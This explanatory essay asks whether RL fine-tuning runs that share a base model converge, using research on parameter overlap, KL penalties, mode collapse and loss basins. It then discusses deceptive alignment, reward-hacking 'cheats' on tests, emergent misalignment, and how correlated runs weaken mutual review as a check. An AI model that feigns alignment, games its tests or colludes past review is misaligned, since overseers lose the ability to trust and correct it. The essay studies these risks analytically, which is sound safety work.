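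### Overlap in changed parameters

Researchers can also compare which parameters each run changes. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B model twice with different seeds. Each run changed 36.7 percent of the parameters. The second run changed 60.5 percent of the parameters that the first run had changed, compared with the 36.7 percent expected if it had picked parameters at random.

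Both runs used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. Mukherjee and colleagues count this as RL, but the model doesn't learn from answers it generates during training, so the exact figures may not hold for methods where it does.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five published models, all RL fine-tuned from one 1.5B base model. The training data differed and one model was trained with a different algorithm, so these were not repeats of one run with new seeds. In one block of the network, the sets of changed parameters had an average Jaccard index of 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. Chance overlap was high because the runs had changed about half of the parameters or more.

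The two studies used different measures, so their figures are not directly comparable. Converted to a Jaccard index, the result from Mukherjee and colleagues is 0.43, against 0.22 by chance. One can then ask how far each result lies along the way from chance to complete overlap:

$$\frac{J - J_{\text{chance}}}{1 - J_{\text{chance}}}$$

This comes to 0.27 for the pair of seeds and 0.26 for the five published models. Both are about a quarter of the way.

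The changes in all five models were concentrated in the same bands of rows and columns, so Zhu and colleagues' description of them as "highly consistent across runs" fits the broad pattern. It overstates the agreement on individual parameters. The overlap there is only modestly greater than chance, although a network has so many parameters that luck could not produce even that excess. In the experiment with two seeds, about two in five of the parameters that one run changed were left unchanged by the other.

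The overlap also leaves out the direction and size of each change, so two runs that push a parameter in opposite directions count as agreeing. It depends on numerical precision too, because models often store their parameters in a format that rounds away very small changes. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which makes each change larger, most of the parameters that had seemed untouched changed.

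Sharing a base model seems to matter more for this overlap than sharing the rest of the recipe. Mukherjee and colleagues also compared two models trained from the same starting point with different seeds, data and algorithms. Of the parameters that changed in one, 59.1 percent had also changed in the other, compared with 23.0 percent expected by chance. Such overlap doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, because behaviour also depends on how far each parameter moves and in which direction.

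### Traits and models still to be compared

Nearly all of these experiments measured how often a model succeeds at a task, which doesn't show whether it would deceive a user or what goals it would pursue with more freedom. The work by Zheng and colleagues comes closest to measuring a safety-relevant trait, since slow programs that pass only small tests are a mild form of reward hacking. The rate of time and memory failures was fairly repeatable across three seeds. Other traits may be less repeatable. In *Why2Speak* (2026), the measured dependence of a model's actions on its stated reasoning changed sign between seeds when the reward was for accuracy.

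The models were also small or mid-sized, with at most 35 billion parameters, and none was a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Computing time is one obstacle to repeating larger runs. A single 32B run by Zheng and colleagues could occupy 256 processors for about 44 hours, or more than 11,000 processor-hours. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 processor-hours, and they did it only once. A curve they fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half, but this isn't evidence that a repeat run would have given the same result.

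Restarting RL from one base model leaves out variation from earlier training. Yu and colleagues make this point about their own three seeds, which all started after a single round of supervised fine-tuning. A developer who also repeats pretraining or supervised fine-tuning could get more variation between runs than these experiments suggest.

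## Why would runs from one base model end up close together?

Repeated RL runs end up close together largely because they start from the same model. The base model determines which behaviours appear in the first attempts, and most training methods then keep each update small. Both causes depend on certain conditions, and runs are likely to differ more when those conditions don't hold.

### What a KL penalty makes optimal

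Developers often charge a model for moving away from its starting point during RL, so that it doesn't lose its other abilities while chasing reward. For a single prompt, write *π₀(y)* for the probability that the base model gives to an output *y*, *π(y)* for the probability after training, and *R(y)* for the reward. The training objective is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

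The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, written KL(*π*‖*π₀*), which is zero when each output has the same probability under both models and positive otherwise. The number *β* sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the base model.

To find the best possible *π*, define a new distribution by reweighting the base model:

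$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

*Z* just makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives *R(y)* = *β* log(*π\*(y)*/*π₀(y)*) + *β* log *Z*. Putting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

*Z* doesn't depend on *π*, and the divergence is zero only when *π* equals *π\**, so *π\** is the only optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows this with the same identity. The formula for *π\** contains the base model, the reward and *β*, but no random seed. Any two runs that reach the optimum therefore give every output the same probability, even if their parameters differ. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) compares the process to updating a belief, with the base model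 as the prior.

Suppose a model can solve a programming task honestly, cheat by exploiting a flaw in the tests, or fail. With *β* = 0.2, a reward of 1 multiplies a behaviour's weight by e⁵, or about 148.

| Behaviour | Base probability | Reward | Weight before dividing by *Z* | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.2 | 1 | 29.68 | 96.9% |
| Cheat | 0.001 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.5% |
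| Failure | 0.799 | 0 | 0.80 | 2.6% |

Honest solutions were 200 times as common as cheats in the base model, and they still are. The general rule for two outputs *a* and *b* is

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\;e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when the rewards are equal, the base ratio survives whatever the value of *β*. When the rewards differ, the ratio depends heavily on *β*. At *β* = 0.2, the cheat would have to earn an extra 0.2 × log 200, or about 1.06, to become as common as the honest solution, which would more than double its reward. At *β* = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, an extra 0.005 would be enough. They tested the rule on a toy problem with one common good answer and one rarer, better answer. The rule predicted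 that the optimum would switch to the rarer answer at a *β* of about 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

Real runs may stop short of the optimum, and a network may be unable to represent it exactly. The objective also covers only the prompts used in training, so a model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how it generalises.

### How RL amplifies what is already there

RL can reinforce a behaviour only if the model produces it. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) traced this process by pretraining their own models, so they knew where each behaviour came from. They mixed mathematical documents with up to three collections of worked answers, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use code, in different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary prose. They then trained the models with RL on school-level word problems, rewarding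 only correct final answers. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections was writing almost nothing but TinyGSM-style code before finishing its first pass through the problems.

The format that dominated after RL was usually the one that had been most accurate at the start, even if it wasn't the most common. In one mixture, 62 percent of the base model's answers followed OpenMathInstruct1 and 28 percent followed TinyGSM, yet TinyGSM dominated after RL. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The base model's shares stayed about the same and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1 dominated after RL, and the final accuracy was lower. Model size also changed the result. When they pretrained a 1B model on all three collections, RL led to prose, which had been the model's rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM.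 The outcome depended on the starting model, but that model's format shares and accuracies weren't enough to predict it.

The KL formula doesn't explain why one format took over so completely. Correct answers to the same problem earn the same reward in any format, so at the optimum they would keep the ratio they had in the base model. Several formats should have survived, unless all but one were almost always wrong. Raising *β* from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some prose answers, although *β* has no effect on that ratio at the optimum. So the path training takes must matter too. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests one reason. If a network can't represent the exact optimum, a small *β* favours whichever available model is correct most often, and such models tend to concentrate on a few answers.

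Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a feedback loop that could have the same effect. In their simplified model with no KL penalty, the probabilities *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* of two outcomes change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where *aᵢ* is the reward for outcome *i* minus the current average reward. Each outcome's push is multiplied by its own probability, because a model learns from an outcome only as often as it samples it. If two outcomes earn equal, above-average rewards, the more common one pulls further ahead. In the programming example, honest solutions would outnumber cheats by about 2,400 to 1 by the time failures had fallen to 2.6 percent, compared with 200 to 1 under the KL penalty.

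This loop makes runs agree if the base model already strongly favours one behaviour. If two equally rewarded behaviours start out equally likely, sampling noise can decide between them, and runs with different seeds may end up with opposite habits. *Speculation on path dependance in large language models*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, guessed for a similar reason that RL fine-tuning would have moderate to high path dependence, meaning that small differences during training would noticeably change the final model. In its example, a model makes ten attempts at a question, and the two correct answers both happen to use British spelling. Training reinforces the spelling along with the correctness, so British spelling becomes more common in the next round. Close agreement in test scores doesn't refute this guess, because spelling rarely affects a score. But when each update averages over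 many problems, training would consistently reinforce British spelling only if it coincided with success on most of them.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this narrowing on tasks with several valid answers, such as colouring a graph so that no two linked points match. They recorded how often two correct answers to the same problem used different solutions. For a 3B model, that rate fell during RL in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before RL, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, and after one type of RL it did so for as few as 22. Pooling answers from two independent models covered more solutions than either model did alone, because different models had settled on different answers.

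### Why runs change similar parameters

Separate runs change partly overlapping sets of parameters, which Zhu and colleagues explain with their three-gate theory. The first gate limits how far each update can move the model's output probabilities. A KL penalty can impose this limit, and so can the clipping rule that most current methods use. In one run without a KL penalty, the divergence still stayed bounded.

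The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained network. Each weight matrix has a few principal directions that carry much of its effect, and a small change along them can alter the outputs sharply. Updates tend to go in other directions when output changes are tightly limited, because parameters can move further there within the limit. Runs from one base model start with the same geometry. The third gate is the rounding of very small changes, which makes the pattern look sharper than it is.

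To test the role of geometry, Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base before training it. They rotated weight matrices and, in one layer, also reordered the attention heads (parallel parts of a layer), without changing the network's outputs. They then compared which parameters changed in this run and in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the altered layers and stayed high elsewhere, so it depends on how pretraining arranged the weights. This is weaker evidence about behaviour, because rotating a layer gives its individual weights new roles. A run could therefore make exactly the same change to what the layer does and still show no overlap.

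Another of their experiments is better evidence that RL can improve a model by changing weights away from the principal directions. They froze the large weights along those directions in a 1.5B model and trained the remaining 70 percent or so. Accuracy and distance from the base model closely matched ordinary training. Training only the half of the weights most aligned with the principal directions produced the worst learning of all the variants they tried.

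Runs also tend to move in a steady direction. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) fitted straight lines to the changes in parameters and token probabilities during training. The fits explained more than 70 percent of the variation in every setting tested, across models from 1.5B to 32B parameters and several algorithms and learning rates. A run that keeps its early direction has fewer chances to diverge, although two such runs can still move in different directions.

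### Do fine-tuned models share a basin?

Researchers often picture training as a walk downhill through a landscape in which height is the loss, a measure of the network's error. A low region surrounded by higher ground is a basin. To check whether two trained networks with parameters *θ_A* and *θ_B* lie in the same one, we can blend them in different proportions:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

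Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the loss of every blend of their weights stays close to or below the straight line between their own losses. A rise above that line is called a barrier. Networks trained from separate random starts usually have a severe barrier between them unless the units of one are first reordered to match the other, according to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026). Sharing the early part of training can also remove the barrier. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) credits this finding to Frankle and colleagues, who in 2020 trained a network for a while, copied it, and continued training the copies with the data in different orders. If the shared phase was long enough, blends of the finished copies also had low loss.

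*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, an Alignment Forum post from around 2023, applied this idea to language models. Separately fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, often had barriers between them and generalised differently to unfamiliar data. Copies of RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained for much longer on more data, did not have such barriers. The author suggested that long pretraining makes one set of features clearly the most useful, so every fine-tuning run relies on them and stays in one basin. Because the largest models of the time had seen most of their data only once, the author inferred that fine-tuning them would be path-dependent. The post covered only supervised fine-tuning, and the author described it as speculative and the work of about two hours.

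Later experiments support the link between a shared start and a shared basin, and suggest that it holds in large models. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the basin around a pretrained model grew with model size. A shared basin would also explain why Zheng and colleagues could mix two RL models with little change in success rate, since both runs had started from the same fine-tuned model. The stable range was narrower at 7B than at 32B. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained 11 models to answer in French, German or Spanish, in two different ways for each language. In all 33 cases, an equal blend of the two versions used the right language more than 87 percent of the time. Moving the same distance in a random direction never preserved the behaviour.

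Models in the same basin can still behave differently. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) fine-tuned a decision-making model with two seeds and found an accuracy barrier of only 0.7 percentage points between the results, but the two models disagreed on 8.3 percent of decisions. The model midway between them disagreed with each about half as often, so behaviour changed gradually along the line. *Flat oceans* (2026) trained small image networks from a shared checkpoint and also found low loss alongside appreciable differences in output. A low barrier between two runs is therefore better evidence that they perform equally well than that they behave the same way.

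### When runs should agree less

Without the KL penalty, a single optimum with mixed behaviour is no longer guaranteed, and the feedback loop can turn a behaviour's small early lead into a habit. Training can still be stable, since clipping limits each step, and Zhao and colleagues got similar performance with no penalty. The risk of runs diverging is greatest where the base model produces equally rewarded behaviours at similar rates.

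Long training gives small differences more time to grow. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained models from two families with five RL recipes. With all five, including two that penalised moving away from a reference model, accuracy improved for a long time and then suddenly collapsed. Their theory, which rests on idealised assumptions, is that training concentrates on a single strategy until too few remain to solve varied problems. A fixed penalty can't prevent this if the reward gap between the best strategy and the next is large compared with *β*, which also follows from the ratio formula above. They expect occasional runs to avoid collapse. Near the point of collapse, the same recipe could therefore produce one run that collapses and another that doesn't.

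High learning rates weaken both the limit on each step and the pull of the basin. According to the forum post on supervised fine-tuning, a very large learning rate could carry a model into a different basin. Zhu and colleagues saw something similar in RL. At high learning rates, a method that trains the principal directions often collapsed early, while one that left those directions alone was more stable.

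The last condition is a reward that favours something the base model rarely does. If a cheat with a base probability of 0.001 earned enough extra reward, every run that reached the optimum would cheat. But a run can't reinforce the cheat until it has sampled it, which is partly luck, so some runs might start cheating long before others. The measured agreement comes mostly from tasks that the base model could already do fairly often, where this luck matters less.

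### What agreement implies about other base models

The base model supplies the probabilities that the reward reweights, the habits that sampling amplifies, the geometry that steers the updates and the basin they stay in. Runs that share a base model are therefore not independent evidence about what RL does to other base models. Adding more seeds averages out the differences between seeds, but not the differences between base models.

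The size of that variation has to be measured separately. It isn't always small, even when the pretraining data are the same, as shown by the models that ended up with code at 150 million parameters and prose at 1 billion. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models that differed only in their pretraining seed. The models' predictions first grew more alike and then moved sharply apart. Later in training, the larger models' predictions slowly converged again, but those of the smaller models never did.

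## Does a tight cluster have to be a safe one?

Training runs that share a base model, data and rewards also share any flaws in them, so the resulting models can behave alike and all behave badly. In the same way, a bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy gives nearly the same wrong weight every morning. Low run-to-run variance means that the cluster of models is small, but whether the cluster is safe depends on the behavior those models share.

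### Spread and location

Suppose developers want some trait *x* to have the value *t*, and the runs of their recipe have an average of *μ*. The average squared distance from the target is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-t)^2\big] = (\mu-t)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(x)$$

This follows from writing *x* − *t* as (*x* − *μ*) + (*μ* − *t*), squaring, and averaging. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from *μ* average to zero. Statisticians call *μ* − *t* the bias.

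Suppose the target is a model that never lies. Three runs of one recipe produce models that lie in 29, 30 and 31 percent of conversations. Their average squared error is 900.67, of which 900 comes from bias and 0.67 from variance. Three runs of another recipe produce models that lie in 0, 3 and 9 percent of conversations. Their average squared error is 30, of which 16 comes from bias and 14 from variance. The second recipe's results vary more but are much closer to the target.

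Developers can estimate the variance by comparing seeds, but to estimate the bias they need a target and a test that measures the trait in the situations that matter.

### Bias and variance within one model

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used the same split to study the errors that capable models make. They asked a finished model each question at least 30 times, without retraining it, and looked at how its errors varied. On a multiple-choice question, bias is a tendency to pick the same wrong option, and variance is a tendency to switch between options. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance.

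Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, programming and safety questions. Errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even between attempts at the same question, although longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest questions, though the latter trend was noisy. They concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

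RobertM disputed that conclusion in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objecting that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday meaning. Behavior can fit one meaning without fitting the other. For example, a burglar who tries a different window each night acts inconsistently but has a single goal. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave the conclusion open.

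Whoever is right, variance between one model's answers is different from variance between runs. With both included, and *x* now standing for a single answer, the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-t)^2\big] = (\mu-t)^2 + \sigma^2_{\text{runs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{answers}}$$

Every run of a recipe could produce a model that cheats unpredictably in 30 percent of its attempts. The runs would be practically identical even though each model was erratic.

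When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. They divided bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. All seeds of a recipe would share the second part. Hägele and colleagues thought their own tasks had no serious flaw of this kind, but they worry that where the objective is badly specified, this part of the bias would dominate as models become more capable.

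### Hubinger's two pictures of training

The most serious flaw that runs might share is deceptive alignment. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) analyses it under two assumptions about how training works. With high path dependence, runs of the same procedure can end in very different models, so predicting the result requires tracing how the model develops. With low path dependence, similar procedures all reach essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on. Runs behave alike on the training data in both cases, but the cases differ in whether runs also behave alike on other inputs.

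Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence was that fine-tuned copies of BERT generalised differently, and that some RL setups learned a task in one run and almost nothing in the next.

Hubinger's evidence for low path dependence included grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic seems to learn nothing general for a long time and then arrives at the exact rule. A questioner noted that the effect in that example depended on weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters. Hubinger also cited work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared ordinary training with drawing parameters at random and keeping only the draws that performed well. A given network had a similar probability of turning up either way, which suggests that the path taken in training has little effect on which network results.

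Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought high path dependence was also plausible, with a continuum between them. The close agreement between RL fine-tuning runs fits low path dependence better. However, most of that evidence is scores on tasks much like the training tasks, whereas Hubinger was asking about behaviour in new situations.

### How deception could arise in either picture

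Hubinger assumes training is so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its trainers want. In one experiment, an agent trained on game levels where the coin was always at the right-hand edge learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin would expose the difference. Even with enough variety of this kind, three kinds of model would behave perfectly in training. Hubinger describes them using an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible.

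| Kind of model | Person in the analogy | Why it behaves well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Jesus, who has the same values as God | The intended goal is its own goal |
| Corrigibly aligned | Martin Luther, who studies the Bible to learn what to do | Its goal is to find out what its trainers want and do it |
| Deceptively aligned | Blaise Pascal, who obeys for fear of hell | It has a different long-term goal, which good behaviour protects for now |

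With high path dependence, training probably ends at the outcome it can reach by a short route with large gains along the way. Early in training, a model picks up rough proxies for the intended goal, such as "go right". To produce internal alignment, training would have to perfect these proxies before the model learned that it was in training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely, because refining a proxy brings smaller and smaller gains, while learning about the world keeps improving performance.

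To produce corrigible alignment, training would have to replace the proxies with a pointer to what the model already knows about its trainers' wishes. That pointer can easily be slightly off. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but not if a human raised it. Each error of this kind lowers performance and takes more training to fix.

Deceptive alignment requires only the small change of turning a proxy into a long-term goal. A model that understands training and has the long-term goal of collecting coins can infer that it should behave as its trainers want for now and collect coins later. Training would then stop shaping the goal, because any other long-term goal would lead to the same good behaviour.

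With low path dependence, training is likely to produce the kind of model it favours overall, whatever route it takes. Hubinger expects it to favour algorithms that take little code to write down. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so the difference in code length comes from the goal. The intended goal may be complicated, while a deceptive model can have the simplest possible long-term goal. The more complicated the intended goal is, the greater the advantage of deception.

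A preference for fast algorithms would make deception less likely, because a deceptive model has to spend time reasoning from its real goal to good behaviour. Hubinger doubts this will help much, since fast algorithms seem to generalise badly. In a translation experiment, networks only just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new data.

Hubinger's best guess was that training leads to deception by default in both scenarios, though it was unclear how strongly. Hubinger expressed the strength of this tendency in bits, each of which doubles the odds. If training favours deception by 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1, fairly modest changes to the procedure might reverse the outcome. At 10,000 bits, developers might need fundamentally different training.

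On this analysis, convergence between runs doesn't show that the resulting models are safe. With low path dependence, every run of a recipe reaches the same solution, so either all the models are deceptive or none are, whereas with high path dependence some might be deceptive and others not.

### Checks made midway through training

Agreement between seeds is only one part of path dependence. Hubinger and Vivek Hebbar listed several others, which they suspected go together but had not shown to:

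- how much small changes to the procedure alter the final model
- whether final models fall into distinct groups, and whether a run stays in its group once there
- how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one, and how much early interventions matter
- whether internal mechanisms learned early survive to the end
- whether a general rule, such as "the simplest solution wins", predicts the result without following training step by step

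These properties affect how much developers can learn by testing a model before training ends. With low path dependence, a late reorganisation could remove the traits a midway check had found. For example, a model might be honest midway through training because of one mechanism, then learn a more efficient one that replaces it. With high path dependence, early traits tend to persist, so early checks and corrections are more useful. Convergence might therefore make the final model easier to predict from other finished runs but harder to predict from its own earlier stages.

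RL fine-tuning may not involve that trade-off. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* found that parameters and token probabilities changed along roughly straight lines during RL. At least on those measures, you can predict the finished model fairly well from a half-trained one, even though separate runs also reach similar scores.

### Do networks find deception simple?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reject the simplicity argument, partly because it gives "simple" no fixed meaning. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives likely algorithms short descriptions, then calling deceptive models simple only restates the claim that they are likely. It could also mean easy for real networks to learn, but they say no plausible account of this supports scheming. Networks favour functions whose outputs change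 little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must switch from obedience to betrayal on a subtle cue. Scheming also seems to need chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard to fit into a network that works like a collection of shallower ones. This last point is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, because every token they write gives the network another pass.

One commenter replied that the simplest goal would obviously be a bad one, so a preference for simple goals is not very reassuring, but granted that deception takes more computation than honesty. Another commenter brought up the coin experiment, in which moving the coin in a couple of percent of training levels was enough to make the agent seek coins. Many stranger goals would also have fit those levels, but training produced none of them. However, that agent was far too limited to scheme, so the result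 may not apply to models that can.

Carlsmith thinks deceptive models can probably have simpler goals than other models, but that the advantage may be tiny. Any model able to scheme already has concepts such as honesty and reward, so training only has to point to one of them. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, pointing to an average concept instead of the simplest possible one takes at most 50 extra parameters, in a model that may have a trillion.

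Carlsmith also sees a tension between strong convergence and deception. A deceptive model behaves well to protect its goal. If training keeps simplifying goals until every run has the same one, good behaviour can't protect any other goal, and a model that knew this might have no reason to start pretending. This complicates the worry that every run could be deceptive. But as Carlsmith pointed out in reply to Belrose and Pope, some arguments for scheming depend on the path of training, and objections to the counting and simplicity arguments don't address those.

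These disputes were still going in May 2026, when *Counting arguments in AI safety* restated the counting argument. That argument holds only if there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome, in this case safety. Agreement between runs is evidence that training selects strongly from the space of possible models, but to have a strong reason to expect safety, we would also need evidence that training selects safe ones.

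### Clusters in bad places

Two experiments with supervised fine-tuning show models converging on bad behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32B Qwen model on risky financial advice, which made its answers to unrelated questions harmful too. They tried to prevent this by varying the learning schedule, which sets how large the parameter updates are at each stage of training. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, some restarted it partway and others raised and lowered it in cycles. Other language models graded the answers from 0 (totally harmful) to 100 (totally harmless).

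Zhang and colleagues looked for a run that had learned the financial advice better than another run but gave less harmful answers elsewhere. The largest such gap was 17 points on a set of 24 questions. It shrank to 4 points on 200 everyday questions and to 2 points on 320 questions designed to test for harm, so most of the difference was noise from the small test. The average score on those 320 questions was only 22. The runs therefore behaved almost equally badly despite their different schedules. The experiment covered one model and one dataset, and varied the schedule instead of the seed, so it is evidence of convergence under a small change to the training recipe.

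Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) varied the random seed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned a 1B Llama model and a 7B Mistral model on Dolly and Alpaca, two general question-and-answer datasets from which other researchers had removed anything related to safety. They trained five models for each of the four combinations of model and dataset, and gave each one 440 unsafe requests, such as requests for help with crimes. In every case, fine-tuning substantially raised the harmfulness score (the share of these requests that a model fulfilled), although the training data were harmless.

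The direction of the change was consistent across seeds, but its size was less so. In the most extreme case, the Llama model trained on Dolly scored from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds after four passes through the data. Some of that range comes from random sampling during the test. With 440 requests, sampling alone could give each score a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points, and five such scores would typically span up to about 4.6 points. Fraser and colleagues emphasise the variation because a researcher with only one run could draw the wrong conclusion about, for example, the effect of sampling temperature. But even the safest of those five runs produced a model that fulfilled nearly three quarters of the unsafe requests.

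In a further test, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written itself. Fine-tuning on these did far less damage, and one version even became slightly safer after the first pass. The harm therefore came mainly from the original answers and hardly at all from the mechanics of fine-tuning. Every seed was trained on those same answers, which is probably why the results clustered.

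### Would human data put the cluster in a good place?

If data largely determine where the cluster lies, training on human text might put it near human values, as Pope argues. Belrose and Pope add that we can predict an AI's goals from the behaviour in its training data, because training teaches it to imitate that behaviour. They acknowledge that the data contain conflicting patterns, and that it is a major open question which of them will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

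Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, sees evidence on both sides. Evolution could not make our ancestors care about reproductive fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. Language models do have concepts such as goodness and honesty, so training can build on them. Developers have also found it fairly easy to produce reasonable assistants. Carlsmith thinks anyone who grew more worried when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely in 2023 should grow less worried when later chatbots don't.

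But AI systems work very differently from human brains, and some of their behaviour is hard to recognise as human. An image classifier can mistake a slightly altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus. Carlsmith also quotes an OpenAI model's reasoning about whether to cheat, in which fragments of strategy alternate with repeated phrases about "illusions" and "marinade".

Carlsmith mainly argues that whether an AI is human-like and whether it is safe are separate questions. A strange model will behave oddly in some situation, but that leads to disaster only if the situation matters and the odd behavior is catastrophic. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an AI will become powerful enough to remake the world according to its goals, in which case even slightly wrong goals could be fatal. Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions safely and accepts correction, and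 knows of no comparable argument that small flaws would defeat that aim. If Carlsmith is right, the safe region is large, and a cluster could land in it without matching human values exactly. The risk grows if a model searches hard through unusual options, because small differences in values then lead to very different choices.

Human-like models could also be dangerous, for instance if they resented shutdown or retraining as a person would. Emergent misalignment may be a human-like failure. On one interpretation, a model trained to write insecure code takes on the character of someone who would write it, and then behaves like that person elsewhere. Training on human text lets a model adopt that character or a kind one, and the rest of its training affects which it adopts.

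### Similar runs fail together

If runs are alike, testing one of them is informative about the others. The same similarity means that they tend to fail together. Suppose each run has a probability *q* of some serious flaw, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Then

$$P(\text{B flawed}\mid\text{A sound}) = q(1-\rho), \qquad P(\text{B flawed}\mid\text{A flawed}) = q+\rho(1-q)$$

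With *q* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.9, finding that run A is sound cuts the chance of a flaw in run B from 10 percent to 1 percent, and finding that A is flawed raises it to 91 percent. If the runs were independent, it would stay at 10 percent either way. These figures assume that the test can detect the flaw, which is doubtful for a model that behaves well to pass the test.

Similarity also weakens any safeguard that uses one run to check another. Suppose each run has a 1 in 10 chance of having a particular flaw, and a developer has five runs review each other's work. The chance that all five have the flaw is 1 in 100,000 if the runs are independent, but 1 in 10 if they are identical. A reviewer trained with a different recipe may be less capable, but it is less likely to have the same flaw.

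*Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* applies this reasoning to the whole course of AI development. If advanced systems are all much alike, whether the first one is aligned will largely determine whether later ones are, so aligning the first becomes critical. Developers who reuse a recipe that has produced one safe model would benefit from this similarity, but they would also reproduce any flaw they had missed in that model in every system they built the same way.

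## Can a few matching runs rule out a rare divergent one?

A training recipe might produce a safe model in nearly every run and a dangerous one occasionally. Three runs of such a recipe would probably produce only safe models, so matching results are good evidence about the typical run but not about rare ones. *Bringing Value Models Back* treats the close agreement between three runs as a sign that a training method is robust. That is reasonable for typical scores, but a claim about rare runs needs a different calculation.

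### How many matching runs it takes

If a share *q* of a recipe's runs diverge, the chance that *n* independent runs include no divergent one is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 10 percent, three runs would all match 73 percent of the time. The 95 percent upper bound on *q* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the true share were any larger, *n* runs would have included a divergent one more than 95 percent of the time.

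| Matching runs | Upper bound on the share of divergent runs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A divergent run differs from most runs of its recipe, so the share of divergent runs must be below half. At this confidence level, three or four matching runs therefore rule out none of the possible shares, and five rule out only those between 45 and 50 percent.

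Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a small trial suffers a serious side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a simple formula that works at any confidence level. Lowering the confidence level doesn't help much here, since even at 50 percent, three matching runs leave an upper bound of 21 percent on the rate of divergent runs. For samples of more than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the shortcut 3/*n*. It also warns that finding no cases doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

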